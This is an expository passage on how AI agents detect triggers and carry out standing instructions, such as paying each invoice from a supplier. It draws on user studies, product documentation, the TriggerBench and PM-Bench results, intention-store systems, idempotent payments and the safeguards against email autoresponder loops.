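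Without help, people did badly. On four of the five tasks, at most two of the ten participants found a fully correct repair. On the easiest task, which only required changing a time, five did. Although everyone had taken a tutorial on what IF, WHILE and THEN meant, participants misunderstood at least one of these words in 21 of the 50 unaided sessions, and none of those sessions ended in a fully correct repair. Some participants added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to a rule, expecting it to fire at ten as well, but this stopped the rule from firing at almost any time. Another wrote a rule to arm the alarm at 11pm "WHILE the gate is closed" and thought it would also close the gate.

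Both tools generated possible repairs for the user to choose from. In one, users marked on a timeline when a device had misbehaved, while the other inferred this from what users did by hand, such as closing blinds that had just opened. Participants who used the tools were about as likely to misunderstand the logic as those who didn't. When they did misunderstand it, they still found a fully correct repair in 14 of 23 sessions with the timeline and 12 of 20 with the inferred feedback.

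The tools also had people review rules instead of writing them, which led to new mistakes. Participants misread the text of rules, for instance taking "office" for "outside", in 28 of 50 sessions with one tool and 18 of 50 with the other, but in only one of the 50 sessions without a tool. In ten of the 100 sessions with a tool, the participant rejected every correct repair. One woman rejected a repair that would have stopped a blind from opening at the wrong time, because she thought an extra WHILE would make the blind open more often.

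Anyone who gives an agent an instruction in plain words and then approves a set of fields is in the same position as those reviewers. A preview should help, because people understand "this would have paid four invoices last quarter" more easily than a list of conditions. But when Zhang and colleagues built a preview that showed what each repair would have done in the past, participants consulted it in only 9 of the 100 sessions. An agent could instead include one or two past cases in its confirmation message, though it is still unclear whether people would read them there.

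In one tutorial, OpenAI recommends a more practical check, which is to run the prompt once and look at the result before adding a schedule. This tests the action well but doesn't test the trigger, because a successful trial on an Acme invoice the user picked doesn't show that the agent will notice the next one.

### Waiting for an event or checking for it

After the review, the software has to detect when the trigger occurs. Another service can notify it, or it can check at intervals. The pet-care assistant leaves this to the existing SmartThings rule engine, and Jang cites the cost of running an agent all the time as the reason. The language model runs once, at set-up, and the rule engine then repeats any mistake the model made.

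ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both call a language model each time they run a standing instruction. They differ in what can start a run and how often.

| | ChatGPT event-triggered task | ChatGPT monitoring task | Claude Code scheduled task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a run | A Gmail, Slack or GitHub event | A set time | A set time, a call from other software, or a GitHub event |
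| Upper limit | 30 runs an hour and 720 a day, across all of a user's event-triggered tasks | Once an hour on paid plans, once a day on the free plan | Once an hour for schedules; hourly caps for GitHub events |
| Several events close together | May share one run | One check can cover them all | Each GitHub event starts its own session |

Event triggers are a recent addition to ChatGPT. In June 2026, OpenAI gave it a page for managing scheduled tasks (Bonifacic 2026: *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*). At that point, according to CMOtech, monitoring tasks could only check periodically, and scheduled tasks did not support webhooks, the messages one service sends another when something happens.

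Even an event trigger can miss events that a user would expect "whenever" to cover. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a Slack task responds to new messages in a channel but not to edits, deletions, reactions or direct messages. Suppose a team tells ChatGPT to alert its engineers whenever someone reports an outage. A colleague posts "site seems slow", then edits the message to "site is down for everyone". The edit doesn't start a run, though a person watching the channel would have alerted the engineers.

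Filters can be just as literal. Claude Code users can limit a task to certain pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. According to Anthropic's documentation, a filter that uses a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) has to match the whole title. The pattern "hotfix" would not match a pull request titled "hotfix for login", so the user would need the "contains" option instead.

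Triggers outside the supported apps, such as a price on a website, generally need periodic checks, and these can miss a state that doesn't last long. If a state lasts $d$ minutes, starts at a random time, and the agent checks every $T$ minutes, the chance that a check falls within it is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

If a concert ticket drops below $50 for ten minutes, an hourly check has a one-in-six chance of catching it, and a daily check has a one-in-144 chance. An emailed invoice is much easier to catch because it stays in the inbox. An hourly check will find it after half an hour on average, unless somebody deletes it first. OpenAI's developer guide describes tasks inside an existing chat that can run every few minutes, although OpenAI's help page limits paid plans to one run an hour.

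Periodic checks also mean that an agent has to infer events from changes in state. If it checks a door once an hour, it can tell that the door has opened only by comparing the current reading with a stored earlier one. The system that Chan and colleagues built does this with a short program that a language model writes for each reminder and the home runs at fixed intervals. In their example, the user wants a warning on opening the front door while the stove is on. The program compares the door's current state with the one stored at the last check, and warns the user if the door has gone from closed to open and the stove is drawing power.

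The program is only a few lines long, but it contains several choices that the user never considered. If the door opens and closes between two checks, the user gets no warning. If the door is already open and the stove is on when the user creates the reminder, the warning fires immediately, because the program has no earlier reading and assumes the door was closed. Home Assistant would wait for the door to close and open again. The program also treats any current above zero as the stove being on, so a stove with a lit clock might count as on all day. These choices are all easy to change, but few users would find them by reading the code.

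Some conditions need judgement when the event arrives. For example, no filter on the sender or subject can settle "only if it's a genuine bill". *IntentLint* (2026), a paper on a tool for data analysts, tested how well a language model judges whether rules written in plain language should fire. The model's agreement with human judgement averaged 0.86, where 1 is complete agreement, but ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 depending on the rule. For someone who relies on a single instruction, only the agreement on that rule matters. At 0.64, the agent will often act when they wouldn't have, or hold back when they would have acted.

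### Several events, one run

When several events arrive close together, ChatGPT may handle them in one run. This helps when the instruction is to summarise customer complaints, because the user gets one message instead of six. But if three Acme invoices arrive within a minute, the model may receive them all with a saved prompt that says "pay it". A capable model will normally pay all three, but a less reliable one might pay only the first, even though the instruction applied to every invoice. Neither of OpenAI's pages gives figures on how often this happens. The giver can reduce the risk by writing the prompt for a batch, for example "pay each new Acme invoice, and list the ones you paid".

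All of a user's event-triggered tasks share the hourly limit on runs. A task that responds to every message in a busy Slack channel could therefore use up the thirty runs before the invoice arrives, though grouping makes this less likely. The developer guide says that users can see pending events and start a run for them by hand, but this helps only if they check.

Claude Code drops GitHub events above the hourly caps until the next window begins. The instruction is therefore most likely to fail when activity is highest. For example, a team that asked for a review of every pull request might lose some reviews on the day before a release, when it needs them most.

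A scheduled trigger can catch what an event trigger missed. Claude Code allows both in one task, so a team can have it review each pull request as it opens and also check every night for any that have no review. ChatGPT doesn't let users combine the two, so the user would have to set up a separate nightly task, which counts towards the $20 plan's limit of five active tasks.

### A new session for every firing

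Claude Code normally starts a new session for each run, so two updates to the same pull request produce two sessions, and neither has the other's work in its context. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (April 2026) described a different design, in which each pull request would have one session that keeps receiving its updates, such as comments and failed tests.

The difference affects one of the sample instructions in that announcement, which asks Claude to flag pull requests that touch a login module and post a summary of each in a Slack channel. Suppose the task runs when a pull request opens and again after each of four updates. In the April design, the session would have a record of its first summary and could add a line about what had changed. With separate sessions, the channel may get five summaries unless each session checks Slack first. The team could avoid this by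 running the task only when a pull request opens, but then the task would not report a dangerous change in the third update.

Other examples in Anthropic's documentation also depend on memory. One task labels the issues opened "since the last run". A new session has no memory of the last run, so it has to use external evidence to work out where that run stopped. It could look for issues without a label, which works as long as every earlier run finished its labelling. For payments, the equivalent would be to check the bank statement before paying.

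OpenAI lets users choose between a standalone task, which starts from the saved prompt each time, and a task inside an existing chat, which returns to that chat with its earlier messages. Monitoring tasks can also use information from previous runs. Starting afresh keeps a misunderstanding in one run from carrying over into the next, but the saved prompt must then contain everything the agent needs. Anthropic advises users to make the prompt self-contained and explicit about what success looks like. A giver who spent ten minutes explaining Acme's odd billing habits in a chat, and then said "OK, do that every time", should check that the explanation is in the prompt.

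### What the giver hears afterwards

ChatGPT can send notifications by push message or email. ChatGPT and Claude Code both keep a list of past runs, but these lists can be misleading. In Claude Code, "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure. A run therefore counts as a success even if the agent couldn't reach the issue tracker, said so in its final message and stopped. Anthropic's documentation explains this and tells users to open the run and read the transcript. Few people will do that after every run, because they set up the task to avoid having to think about it.

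Users can also ask Claude why last night's review did nothing, and it will read the log and explain. But they first have to notice that nothing happened, and an event that never started a run leaves no log. For the Acme instruction, a short monthly message would help, such as "Acme sent four invoices. I paid three and left one, because the total looked wrong." The agent should count the invoices in the inbox rather than in its own records, so that the message includes any that failed to start a run.

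The giver's corrections are another source of feedback, but they come only when someone sees the mistake. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the tool that learned from what people did by hand clearly helped when a light came on in a room that was already bright, because people turned it off. It made no significant difference on the two tasks in which a garage door or gate stayed open without anyone noticing at the time. The timeline tool did help there, since users could go back and mark when the door should have closed. An unpaid invoice can also easily go unnoticed, so an agent that waits for corrections may not learn of its mistake until Acme complains.

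## Remembering the instruction and noticing the trigger

Suppose an Acme invoice arrives by email and the agent does nothing. When the person who gave the instruction about Acme asks what it was, the agent quotes it word for word. The agent had the instruction but didn't connect the invoice with it. People do the same when they walk past the post office with a letter in their bag and remember the letter only when somebody asks about it.

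The missing ability is prospective memory, as distinct from retrospective memory, which is recalling something in answer to a question. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) cites an older estimate that prospective memory failures account for roughly half of everyday forgetting. Following work by Einstein and McDaniel in 1990, researchers divide prospective memory into two forms. In the event-based form, something in the surroundings marks the moment to act, such as a colleague walking in or an email arriving. In the time-based form, the moment is a time of day or the end of an interval, so someone has to watch the clock. "Whenever an invoice from Acme arrives, pay it" is event-based, and "every Friday at five, send me a list of what you paid" is time-based. Event-based triggers also include states, such as the house being cold.

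How much of this ability an agent needs depends on the product. ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks need very little, because other software detects the email and passes it to the model with the saved prompt. An agent needs much more if it works through a long session with a dozen standing instructions in the background, or if it has to notice on Tuesday that the account now holds enough for Monday's invoice. In June 2026, Ding and colleagues called the decision about when a stored trigger should lead to action "barely studied". Two benchmarks for it appeared that summer.

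### Recall with and without a question

In earlier tests, a user's request prompted the model to act. When Moghe and colleagues gave models a user's stored instructions and a message such as "I'm hungry", the best method produced exactly the right booking calls 46% of the time. The models of 2023 clearly found it hard to select and combine instructions, but they never had to notice for themselves when to act.

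*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests recall and action using the same dialogues. In each one, a user mentions something early on, such as putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi. After the conversation has moved on, the user writes something innocuous that makes the earlier remark important, such as "I've arrived." A good assistant mentions the cello. To test recall, the benchmark adds a factual question to the end of each dialogue, such as where the cello is.

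GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the questions correctly, even in dialogues of 100,000 tokens (word fragments). When it wasn't asked a question, it gave the reminder more than 90% of the time if the dialogue contained little besides the remark and the trigger, but less than 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. Over the same range, the rate for a much stronger reasoning model from the Qwen family fell from 96% to 44%.

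The likely explanation is that a question contains the words needed to find its answer. A model can use the word "cello" in "Where is the cello?" to find the earlier sentence about it, but "I've arrived" contains no such clue. The benchmark's dialogues about rules the user has set support this explanation. In those dialogues, the trigger usually repeats words from the rule, and GPT-4o still intervened about 90% of the time at 100,000 tokens. In three of the other types of dialogue, more than 94% of triggers shared no content word with the earlier remark.

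This suggests the agent will probably notice an invoice from Acme, because it will normally contain the words "Acme" and "invoice". The agent would find the connection harder to make if a billing firm sent the bill under its own name and headed it "Statement of account". When the agent saves the instruction, it could ask whether Acme bills under any other name.

A remark about a cello also isn't an instruction, so the researchers made a second version of many dialogues in which the user adds a request such as "give me a heads-up if I forget". The table shows GPT-4.1's results for dialogues about things whose state changes, such as an object put somewhere or a setting switched off.

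| Dialogue | Correct with the remark alone | Correct with an explicit request |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 57.4% | 100.0% |
| Trigger plus another request from the user | 25.0% | 60.2% |
| Trigger alone, 40,000 tokens | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| Trigger plus another request, 40,000 tokens | 13.0% | 40.7% |
| Matter already settled, so silence is correct | 82.4% | 73.2% |

An explicit request helps a great deal, and standing instructions are explicit. TriggerBench's headline scores come from remarks alone, so they probably understate how well the same models would follow a standing instruction. But even with an explicit request, GPT-4.1 missed about 40% of the reminders when the user asked for something else in the same message. The explicit request also led the model to give more reminders about matters that the user had already dealt with, as the last row shows.

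### A simulated week

PM-Bench adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study how ageing and illness affect prospective memory. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a sentence or two about what is happening, such as breakfast, and picks one of three ways to continue. It also sees a menu of further actions and can choose any number of them, or none. Some are tasks the user has given it, and others are lures, actions nobody asked for. The week has 81 scored tasks and 74 lures.

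At one step, breakfast is ready and the agent's options include taking an antibiotic at breakfast, finishing an intake form and cleaning a mug. Only the antibiotic is due. The form is a real task, but it has to wait until an appointment portal posts it. The portal is one of eleven channels the agent can't see unless it asks to, including email, a calendar, a bank balance and the clock. Fifteen tasks have triggers that appear only in channels other than the clock. Seven tasks come up on one day and are due on a later day, and eleven updates cancel, change or reschedule something the agent already knows about.

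At each step, the benchmark compares the actions the agent chose with the due set, which here means the tasks that are still valid and whose triggers are met. Over the whole week, it counts the due actions that the agent chose ($TP$), the false alarms ($FP$) and the misses ($FN$). The main score, Set-F1, combines the three counts:

$$\text{Set-F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Suppose ten actions are due. The agent carries out eight of them, misses two, and takes four actions that weren't due. Its score is $16 / (16 + 4 + 2) = 0.727$. An agent that did nothing would score 0, and an agent that chose everything on the menu would also score low because it would have so many false alarms.

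An action taken one step late counts as two errors, a miss at the step when it was due and a false alarm at the step when it happened. The score weights misses and false alarms equally. This is reasonable for a general test, but someone who gave the Acme instruction would probably much rather pay a small late fee than send $4,000 to the wrong company.

### What the agents missed

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight set-ups. The baseline was a single agent with no extra help. Other set-ups added a to-do list that the agent rewrote at every step, or a periodic reminder to check the channels, called a "heartbeat". In one set-up, three specialist agents suggested what to check and what to do, and a coordinator decided. The last two set-ups reused the specialists' suggestions but replaced the coordinator with a vote. The table gives averages over the eight models. Its last column is calculated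 from the hit rates reported for each channel.

| Set-up | Set-F1 | False alarms per week | Channel checks per week | Hits on hidden channels other than the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0% | 25 | 13 | 3.3% |
| With to-do list | 62.8% | 17 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Heartbeat the agent can switch on | 65.1% | 22 | 16 | 10.0% |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 53 | 22 | 10.8% |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 61 | 25 | 15.8% |
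| Three specialists and a coordinator | 45.2% | 34 | 208 | 5.0% |
| Specialists, majority vote | 37.2% | 82 | 208 | 16.7% |
| Specialists, unanimous vote | 35.3% | 35 | 208 | 3.3% |

The eight models averaged 65.1% with the optional heartbeat, and three of them scored 53% or less. The paper's abstract wrongly gives the 65.1% average as the score of the best method, "a GPT-5.4 agent". GPT-5.4's best score was 79.1%, also with the optional heartbeat. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 78.9% without any help.

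The agents' biggest weakness was failing to check for triggers. A single agent with eleven channels to watch made about 13 checks in a week of 80 steps. In one run, a library notice triggered a task, but GPT-5.4 never checked the library channel and so did nothing, although its instructions listed the channel and included a warning that nobody would remind it to look. Agents did much better on tasks that required checking the time, carrying out 60.4% of them with a heartbeat every 30 minutes.

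Email is the channel that matters most for invoices. The benchmark's figures imply two email tasks for each of the eight models, or sixteen attempts per set-up. No set-up got more than one right, and five got none. The sample is tiny, but it supports using ordinary software to detect emails wherever a product allows it. For example, a Gmail trigger can pass on every message from Acme without relying on the model to check the inbox.

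Checking more often didn't solve the problem by itself. The three specialists made a combined total of about 208 checks a week, but the coordinator still carried out only 5% of the hidden-channel tasks. It also did badly on tasks that were plain from the text in front of it, with a hit rate of 45.2%. With fixed heartbeats, agents found more of the hidden triggers but had more than twice as many false alarms. A nudge seems to make an agent more likely to act, whether or not it has found anything.

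Tasks that carried over from one day to another were also hard, with a hit rate of at most 50%. When two actions fell due at the same step in one of GPT-5.4's runs, the agent carried out the one the text suggested and dropped the one it had learned about earlier. The hit rate was at most 47.2% for tasks affected by an update, which matters for standing instructions because people revise them in passing, with messages like "actually, leave Acme until I'm back".

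PM-Bench makes remembering instructions easier than it is in real life, because its menu lists the agent's pending tasks at every step. An inbox has no such list, so an agent managing one has to recall its owner's earlier instructions unaided.

### Acting when nothing is due

An agent that always acts will never miss a trigger, so a test also needs cases where the right response is to do nothing. TriggerBench includes such cases by using matched variants of the same dialogue. In the clean variant, the trigger appears by itself. In the overloaded variant, the user adds an unrelated request to the same message. In the negative variant, something earlier in the dialogue has already settled the matter (for example, the user has restored a security setting), so the model should not mention it.

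| Model | Clean | Overloaded | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

GPT-5.2 with high reasoning hardly ever missed a reminder, but it gave an unnecessary one in more than half of the negative cases. GPT-4o usually stayed silent when it should, but it missed the reminder in more than three-quarters of the overloaded cases.

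Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models may tend to always give reminders. GPT-5.2's results only partly support this. More reasoning greatly improved its score on overloaded cases but barely changed its score on negative cases, so the tendency seems to come from the model itself, whatever its reasoning setting.

The benchmark's overall score partly hides the problem, because 976 of its 1,265 cases call for a reminder. A model that gave the right reminder in all of those cases but never stayed silent in the others would score 77% overall. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning scored 83%.

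An unnecessary reminder wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but the same mistake with a payment is expensive. If the giver writes "I've paid Acme's March bill by card" and the bill arrives by email an hour later, an agent with GPT-5.2's habits might well pay it again. The benchmark doesn't show how often that would happen, since models may be more careful with money than with reminders. But an agent that is good at spotting triggers isn't necessarily good at recognising when a trigger no longer calls for action, and a giver who tests only with invoices that still need paying won't find out whether it is.

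### Agents with other work to do

People forget what they meant to do more often when they are busy, and language models show a similar pattern. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models formatting instructions, such as ending the answer with a particular phrase, and then added other tasks to the same prompt. The models followed the formatting instructions 86–89% of the time without the added tasks and 67–88% of the time with them.

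The kind of instruction made a large difference. Models almost always kept following prohibitions, such as never using a comma or a certain word. They did worst on instructions to do something at the end of the answer, where one model's compliance fell by 50 percentage points. Each kind had only six prompts, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern is plausible. A model can apply "no commas" to every word it writes, but it has to remember an ending at one particular moment, after hundreds of words about something else. "Never pay without asking" and "whenever an invoice arrives, pay it" differ in much the same way.

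Mittal also put the instruction under a prominent heading and added a reminder at the end of the prompt, and compliance rose to 90–100%. That rise overstates the reminder's effect, because those prompts also left out the writing task that had originally come with the instruction, so the models had less to do. Still, a reminder close to the moment of action very probably helps, and products that deliver the saved prompt each time the trigger fires already provide one.

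Long reasoning has a similar effect. TriggerBench placed a hard competition mathematics problem between the user's remark and the trigger. The Qwen model gave the reminder roughly 76% of the time after problems that took it about 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and roughly 40% of the time after problems that took about 50,000. Among attempts of 30,000–50,000 tokens, it gave the reminder more often when it had solved the problem (47.1%) than when it had failed (37.8%). An agent may therefore be worse at noticing that an invoice has arrived after it has worked through a difficult spreadsheet.

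### Why searching a large memory falls short

Many agents keep everything they learn about a user in one store and search it for entries that resemble the current situation. An agent can keep standing instructions there too, and act on one when a search returns it. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows why this gets harder as the store grows.

Suppose the agent reacts whenever an entry looks similar enough to the current message, and each irrelevant entry has a small chance $p$ of passing that test by accident. If there are $N$ such entries and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-p)^N$. To keep that chance at a fixed level $\alpha$, each entry's chance has to shrink to

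$$p_N = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-\alpha)}{N}$$

To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, a relevance test can pass an irrelevant entry only about once in 156 comparisons when the store holds 8 entries, and about once in 40,000 when it holds 2,048. The test strict enough for 2,048 entries also rejects most of the relevant ones. In experiments with recorded conversations, a threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm rate with 8 entries gave a rate of 84–100% with 2,048.

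A cleverer method of deciding can't escape this entirely. If the relevant entry is equally likely to be anywhere in the store, then any method with false-alarm rate $\alpha$, even a language model that reads every entry, finds it at most

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\chi^2}{N}}$$

of the time, where $\chi^2$ measures how different a relevant entry looks from an irrelevant one. When $N$ grows tenfold, $\chi^2$ has to grow tenfold as well to keep the same limit.

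An agent should store standing instructions separately from its other memories. Few people will give an agent more than a few dozen standing instructions, while a general memory can reach thousands of entries within months. Even with a short list, the threshold for noticing a trigger needs adjusting as the list grows, since a threshold set for 8 instructions would give about 12% false alarms with 20.

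Searching by similarity also turns up irrelevant text. On TriggerBench, Chen and Wang found that similarity-based methods recalled at most 9% of the relevant remarks when they kept false alarms low. TriggerBench deliberately uses triggers that don't resemble the remarks, so everyday cases should be easier. For *Memory That Looks Forward*, Groff (2026) had a language model write 48 dialogues without tuning them to defeat a search. The original commitment ranked in the bottom half of the conversation for similarity to its trigger in only 17–29% of them. Even in these easier dialogues, a plain search put the commitment among its top five results only 55% of the time. Groff's work is preliminary and the dialogues are synthetic.

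A more promising approach is to store information along with predictions of when it might matter. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProMemAgent*, describe an assistant that uses wearable devices to take in what a person sees and hears. When it stores an observation, such as the oat milk running out, it also writes down times and situations in which the observation might matter, such as passing a grocery store. Later it compares the current situation with both those predictions and the original observation. It also links each observation to later developments, so it can tell when someone has already bought the milk.

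The system reached a Set-F1 of 75.2% on its developers' own benchmark, compared with 65.5% for GPT-5.4 reading the whole history. This comparison favours the system, because its developers had trained its model on similar cases and GPT-5.4 had no such training. The tests that removed parts of the system are more informative. Without the predicted situations, its Set-F1 fell to 46.8%, although it could still retrieve the right event for 99.5% of direct questions. Without the links to later developments, it offered unneeded help in 14.7% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, up from 4.3%.

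The assistant in this benchmark has to guess what the person would want, because nobody gives it an instruction. In the Acme example, the person has already said what they want, but the agent could still use the same technique to prepare for unusual forms of the trigger. When it saves the instruction, it might note that the bill could come from a billing firm, or arrive as a link to a payment page or a photo of a paper letter.

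### Keeping intentions as records

Two recent systems keep intentions in a dedicated store. In a typed store, each intention is a record with fixed fields, so ordinary code can check and update it. Zhao and Wu's Prospective Intention Store holds each intention's trigger, action and status, and goes through four operations at every step.

| Operation | What it does | With the Acme instruction |
|---|---|---|
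| Form | A language model turns a new commitment into a record | Trigger: an invoice from Acme; action: pay it; status: pending |
| Revise | The model checks whether new information reschedules, overrides or cancels a record, and code makes the change | "Forward Acme's invoices to Priya instead" replaces the action |
| Filter | Code sets aside records that can't be due yet, and keeps those that depend on a channel the agent hasn't checked | On Tuesday, Friday's report drops out; the Acme record stays, because the agent hasn't looked in the inbox |
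| Decide | The model checks the channels, judges which triggers the evidence meets and chooses the actions; code marks them as done | The agent finds an invoice and forwards it to Priya |

Linking a pending record to a channel is probably the most useful idea here. The record lists the inbox as a place to look, whereas in PM-Bench's other set-ups the agent had to think of checking its email. The number of channels to watch therefore depends on what the user has asked for.

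With this store, DeepSeek-Chat scored 82.9% on PM-Bench, compared with 67.7% without one. It missed none of the seven tasks that carried over from one day to another, down from four, and two of the nine that an update affected, down from five. Six general-purpose memory systems lowered the same model's score to 46.5–58.3%. With the store, a simulated week took about 16 minutes to run instead of just over one minute.

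The store would still drop a "whenever" instruction because it marks each intention as done after one firing. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this with PRO-MEMORY, a system described in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*. Each of its records holds an objective, an optional condition, a label of "once" or "recurring", and links to the supporting messages. A recurring intention stays pending after the agent acts, so the Acme instruction remains active, but the agent needs further records to pay each invoice exactly once.

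PRO-MEMORY also leaves the choice of action until the trigger occurs. For Acme, the objective might be "keep Acme's bills paid", and the agent would decide on the day whether to use a bank transfer or Acme's new payment page. This makes the instruction less likely to fail when circumstances change, but it gives the agent more room to do something the person who gave the instruction didn't have in mind.

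At each step, the model checks the intentions that might be affected and chooses one of five responses for each: act, wait, look for a missing fact, treat it as satisfied, or treat it as withdrawn. For example, suppose a user asks the agent to share some slides once they are approved. A discussion of revisions leads the model to check the request, but it should wait. In one PM-Bench case, the user cancelled a planned call to an insurance desk. PRO-MEMORY dropped the intention, but a general memory system later proposed the call because the old request still looked relevant.

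### How much the records help

The fairest comparison is between the same model with and without a store. The table gives Set-F1 on PM-Bench.

| System | Model | Without a store | With a store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective Intention Store | DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 82.9% |
| Prospective Intention Store | Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% | 70.1% |
| Prospective Intention Store | Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 57.2% |
| Prospective Intention Store | Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 66.2% |
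| PRO-MEMORY | Kimi K2.5 | 51.8% | 76.2% |
| PRO-MEMORY | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 76.0% |
| PRO-MEMORY | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 73.2% |
| PRO-MEMORY | GLM-4.7 | 42.2% | 70.7% |
| PRO-MEMORY | GPT-4o | 47.8% | 70.1% |

Every model improved by at least 12 points, which is strong evidence that this kind of record-keeping helps on PM-Bench. The gains look smaller next to GPT-5.4's score of 79.1% with only an optional heartbeat. Zhao and Wu instead compare their result with the 65.1% average, which they call the best published score, so their lead looks like 18 points when it is about 4. PRO-MEMORY's best result is below GPT-5.4's. Nobody has reported results for GPT-5.4 with either store, and neither system's developers ran both on the same model, so it is unclear which is better or how much a strong model would gain.

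With the Claude models, PRO-MEMORY also received feedback from the benchmark's scorer after each simulated day and used it to guide later decisions. In repeated runs on three models, its average lead over the best rival memory system was 3.9 points with the feedback and 1.9 without. A real agent would get that kind of feedback only if its user noticed the mistakes and pointed them out.

It is also unclear which parts of these systems improve performance. Bei and colleagues tried discarding every pending intention whenever a new event arrived, so that PRO-MEMORY could no longer carry intentions forward. Scores fell by only about 2 points on each of the two Claude models, probably because the menu keeps showing the tasks and the model can still read the earlier conversation. Removing the links from each intention to its supporting messages lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by more than 8 points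 and more than doubled its false alarms. On this benchmark, then, the records seem to help mainly with judging whether something is due, and less with remembering it. Remembering might matter much more in a real inbox, which has no menu. Zhao and Wu haven't yet tested how much each of their four operations contributes.

All of these scores come from one simulated week, the only one released for PM-Bench. A lead of 4 points on 81 tasks amounts to about five tasks. Chance also plays a part. In the original study, the smallest of the three Qwen3 models scored 71.9% with the optional heartbeat, while the two larger ones scored 50% or less, and it's hard to think of a good reason for that. The Revise operation may also be designed too closely around the test, since it handles rescheduling, overriding and cancelling, which are exactly the three kinds of update in the benchmark. A message like "go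 easy on Acme this month, they've had a fire" doesn't fit any of these.

No model newer than GPT-5.4 appears to have a published PM-Bench score. Bei and colleagues used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to help run their experiments, but the agents they tested ran on older models. Newer models would probably miss fewer triggers, but given GPT-5.2's results on TriggerBench, they may not raise fewer false alarms.

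## Repeated triggers, loops and conflicting rules

An agent that catches every trigger can still act too many times. Suppose its instruction is to pay whenever an invoice from Acme arrives. On 3 March, Acme emails invoice 1047, for $400, and the agent pays it. On 20 March, Acme sends a reminder with the same invoice attached, because its accounts department hasn't noticed the payment. On 24 March, it sends a corrected copy for $380, because one cartridge never shipped. An invoice has now arrived three times, but the giver owes only $380 in total.

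### One debt, three emails

What the agent pays depends on what it counts as one occasion.

| One occasion is | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each email | $400, $400, $380 | $1,180 |
| Each different document | $400, $380 | $780 |
| Each invoice number | $400 | $400 |
| Each debt | $400, then a $20 refund to claim | $380 |

The invoice number is the best of the simple tests, but if Acme gave the corrected copy a new number, the agent would pay for the same supplies twice. A looser test, such as "same sender and same amount", could lead the agent to skip a payment that is due. If the supplies cost $400 every month, the agent would mistake April's invoice for a copy of March's and never pay it.

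The right unit also depends on the action. If the instruction were to file Acme's emails in a folder, all three would count. If it were to text the giver about Acme's invoices, the giver would probably want to hear about the correction but not the reminder. The agent can decide by asking what running the action again would add.

Some actions are safe to repeat. Programmers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting the heating to 20 degrees is idempotent, and raising it by two degrees isn't. Sending $400 isn't either, but the agent can reframe the task as bringing the total paid up to the total owed. If $o$ is the latest correct price of the order and $s$ is what the agent has already sent, the next payment is

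$$p = \max(0,\ o - s)$$

This gives $400 for the first email and nothing for the other two. If the correction had raised the price to $430, the agent would have sent another $30.

The formula needs an accurate value of $s$, and a crash can make that value wrong. If the agent pays and then crashes before recording the payment, the next run pays again. If it records the payment first and crashes before paying, the invoice stays unpaid. Some payment services prevent the double payment by accepting a reference with each request and ignoring a second request that has the same reference. An agent could build the reference from the order number and its record of what it has sent. A run that doesn't know about the earlier payment would then produce the same reference, and the service would ignore the second request.

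### How email programs stopped answering each other

The same question came up decades ago with out-of-office replies. If Ana emails Ben while both have automatic replies switched on, his software replies to her email, hers replies to that, and so on. At one reply every two seconds, the two programs would send about 43,000 emails a day.

Mailing lists can make this much worse. If three members of a list are away and their software replies to the whole list, each automatic reply sets off two more, and the twentieth round alone contains about 1.6 million messages. Programmers call this "sorcerer's apprentice mode".

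Drafts of guidance on the problem circulated in the mid-1990s. The internet standard that deals with it, RFC 3834, came from Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*. Showalter and Freed (2008), in *Sieve Email Filtering*, then built its advice into RFC 5230, which adds out-of-office replies to the Sieve filtering language. Their main safeguards are these:

| Safeguard | What the software does |
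|---|---|
| Limit per sender | Sends the same reply to the same address at most once in a set period, by default seven days |
| Automatic mail | Doesn't answer messages whose header marks them as automatic |
| Mailing lists | Doesn't answer list mail, or mail that doesn't name its user among the recipients |
| Marking | Labels its own replies as automatic in the header |
| Return address | Replies only to the address that receives delivery failures, and leaves that address blank on its own reply |

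The safeguards overlap, so one can stop a loop when another fails. If both programs follow the rules, Ben's sends one marked reply and Ana's doesn't answer it. If Ben's program is an old one that marks nothing and answers everything, the limit per sender still ends the exchange. Ana's program replies once, Ben's replies again, and Ana's then stops because it has already written to Ben that week.

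The Sieve extension also has to define "the same reply". In an example from Showalter and Freed, a coyote emails a roadrunner about a software bug and then about dinner. The roadrunner has set up a different reply for each subject, so the coyote receives both. But a user can give several replies a shared name, called a handle, so that the software treats them as one. Someone who writes about lunch and later about dinner would then be told only once that the user is away. The handle lets the user decide what counts as a repeat, which the software couldn't determine from the wording.

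### Which defaults carry over

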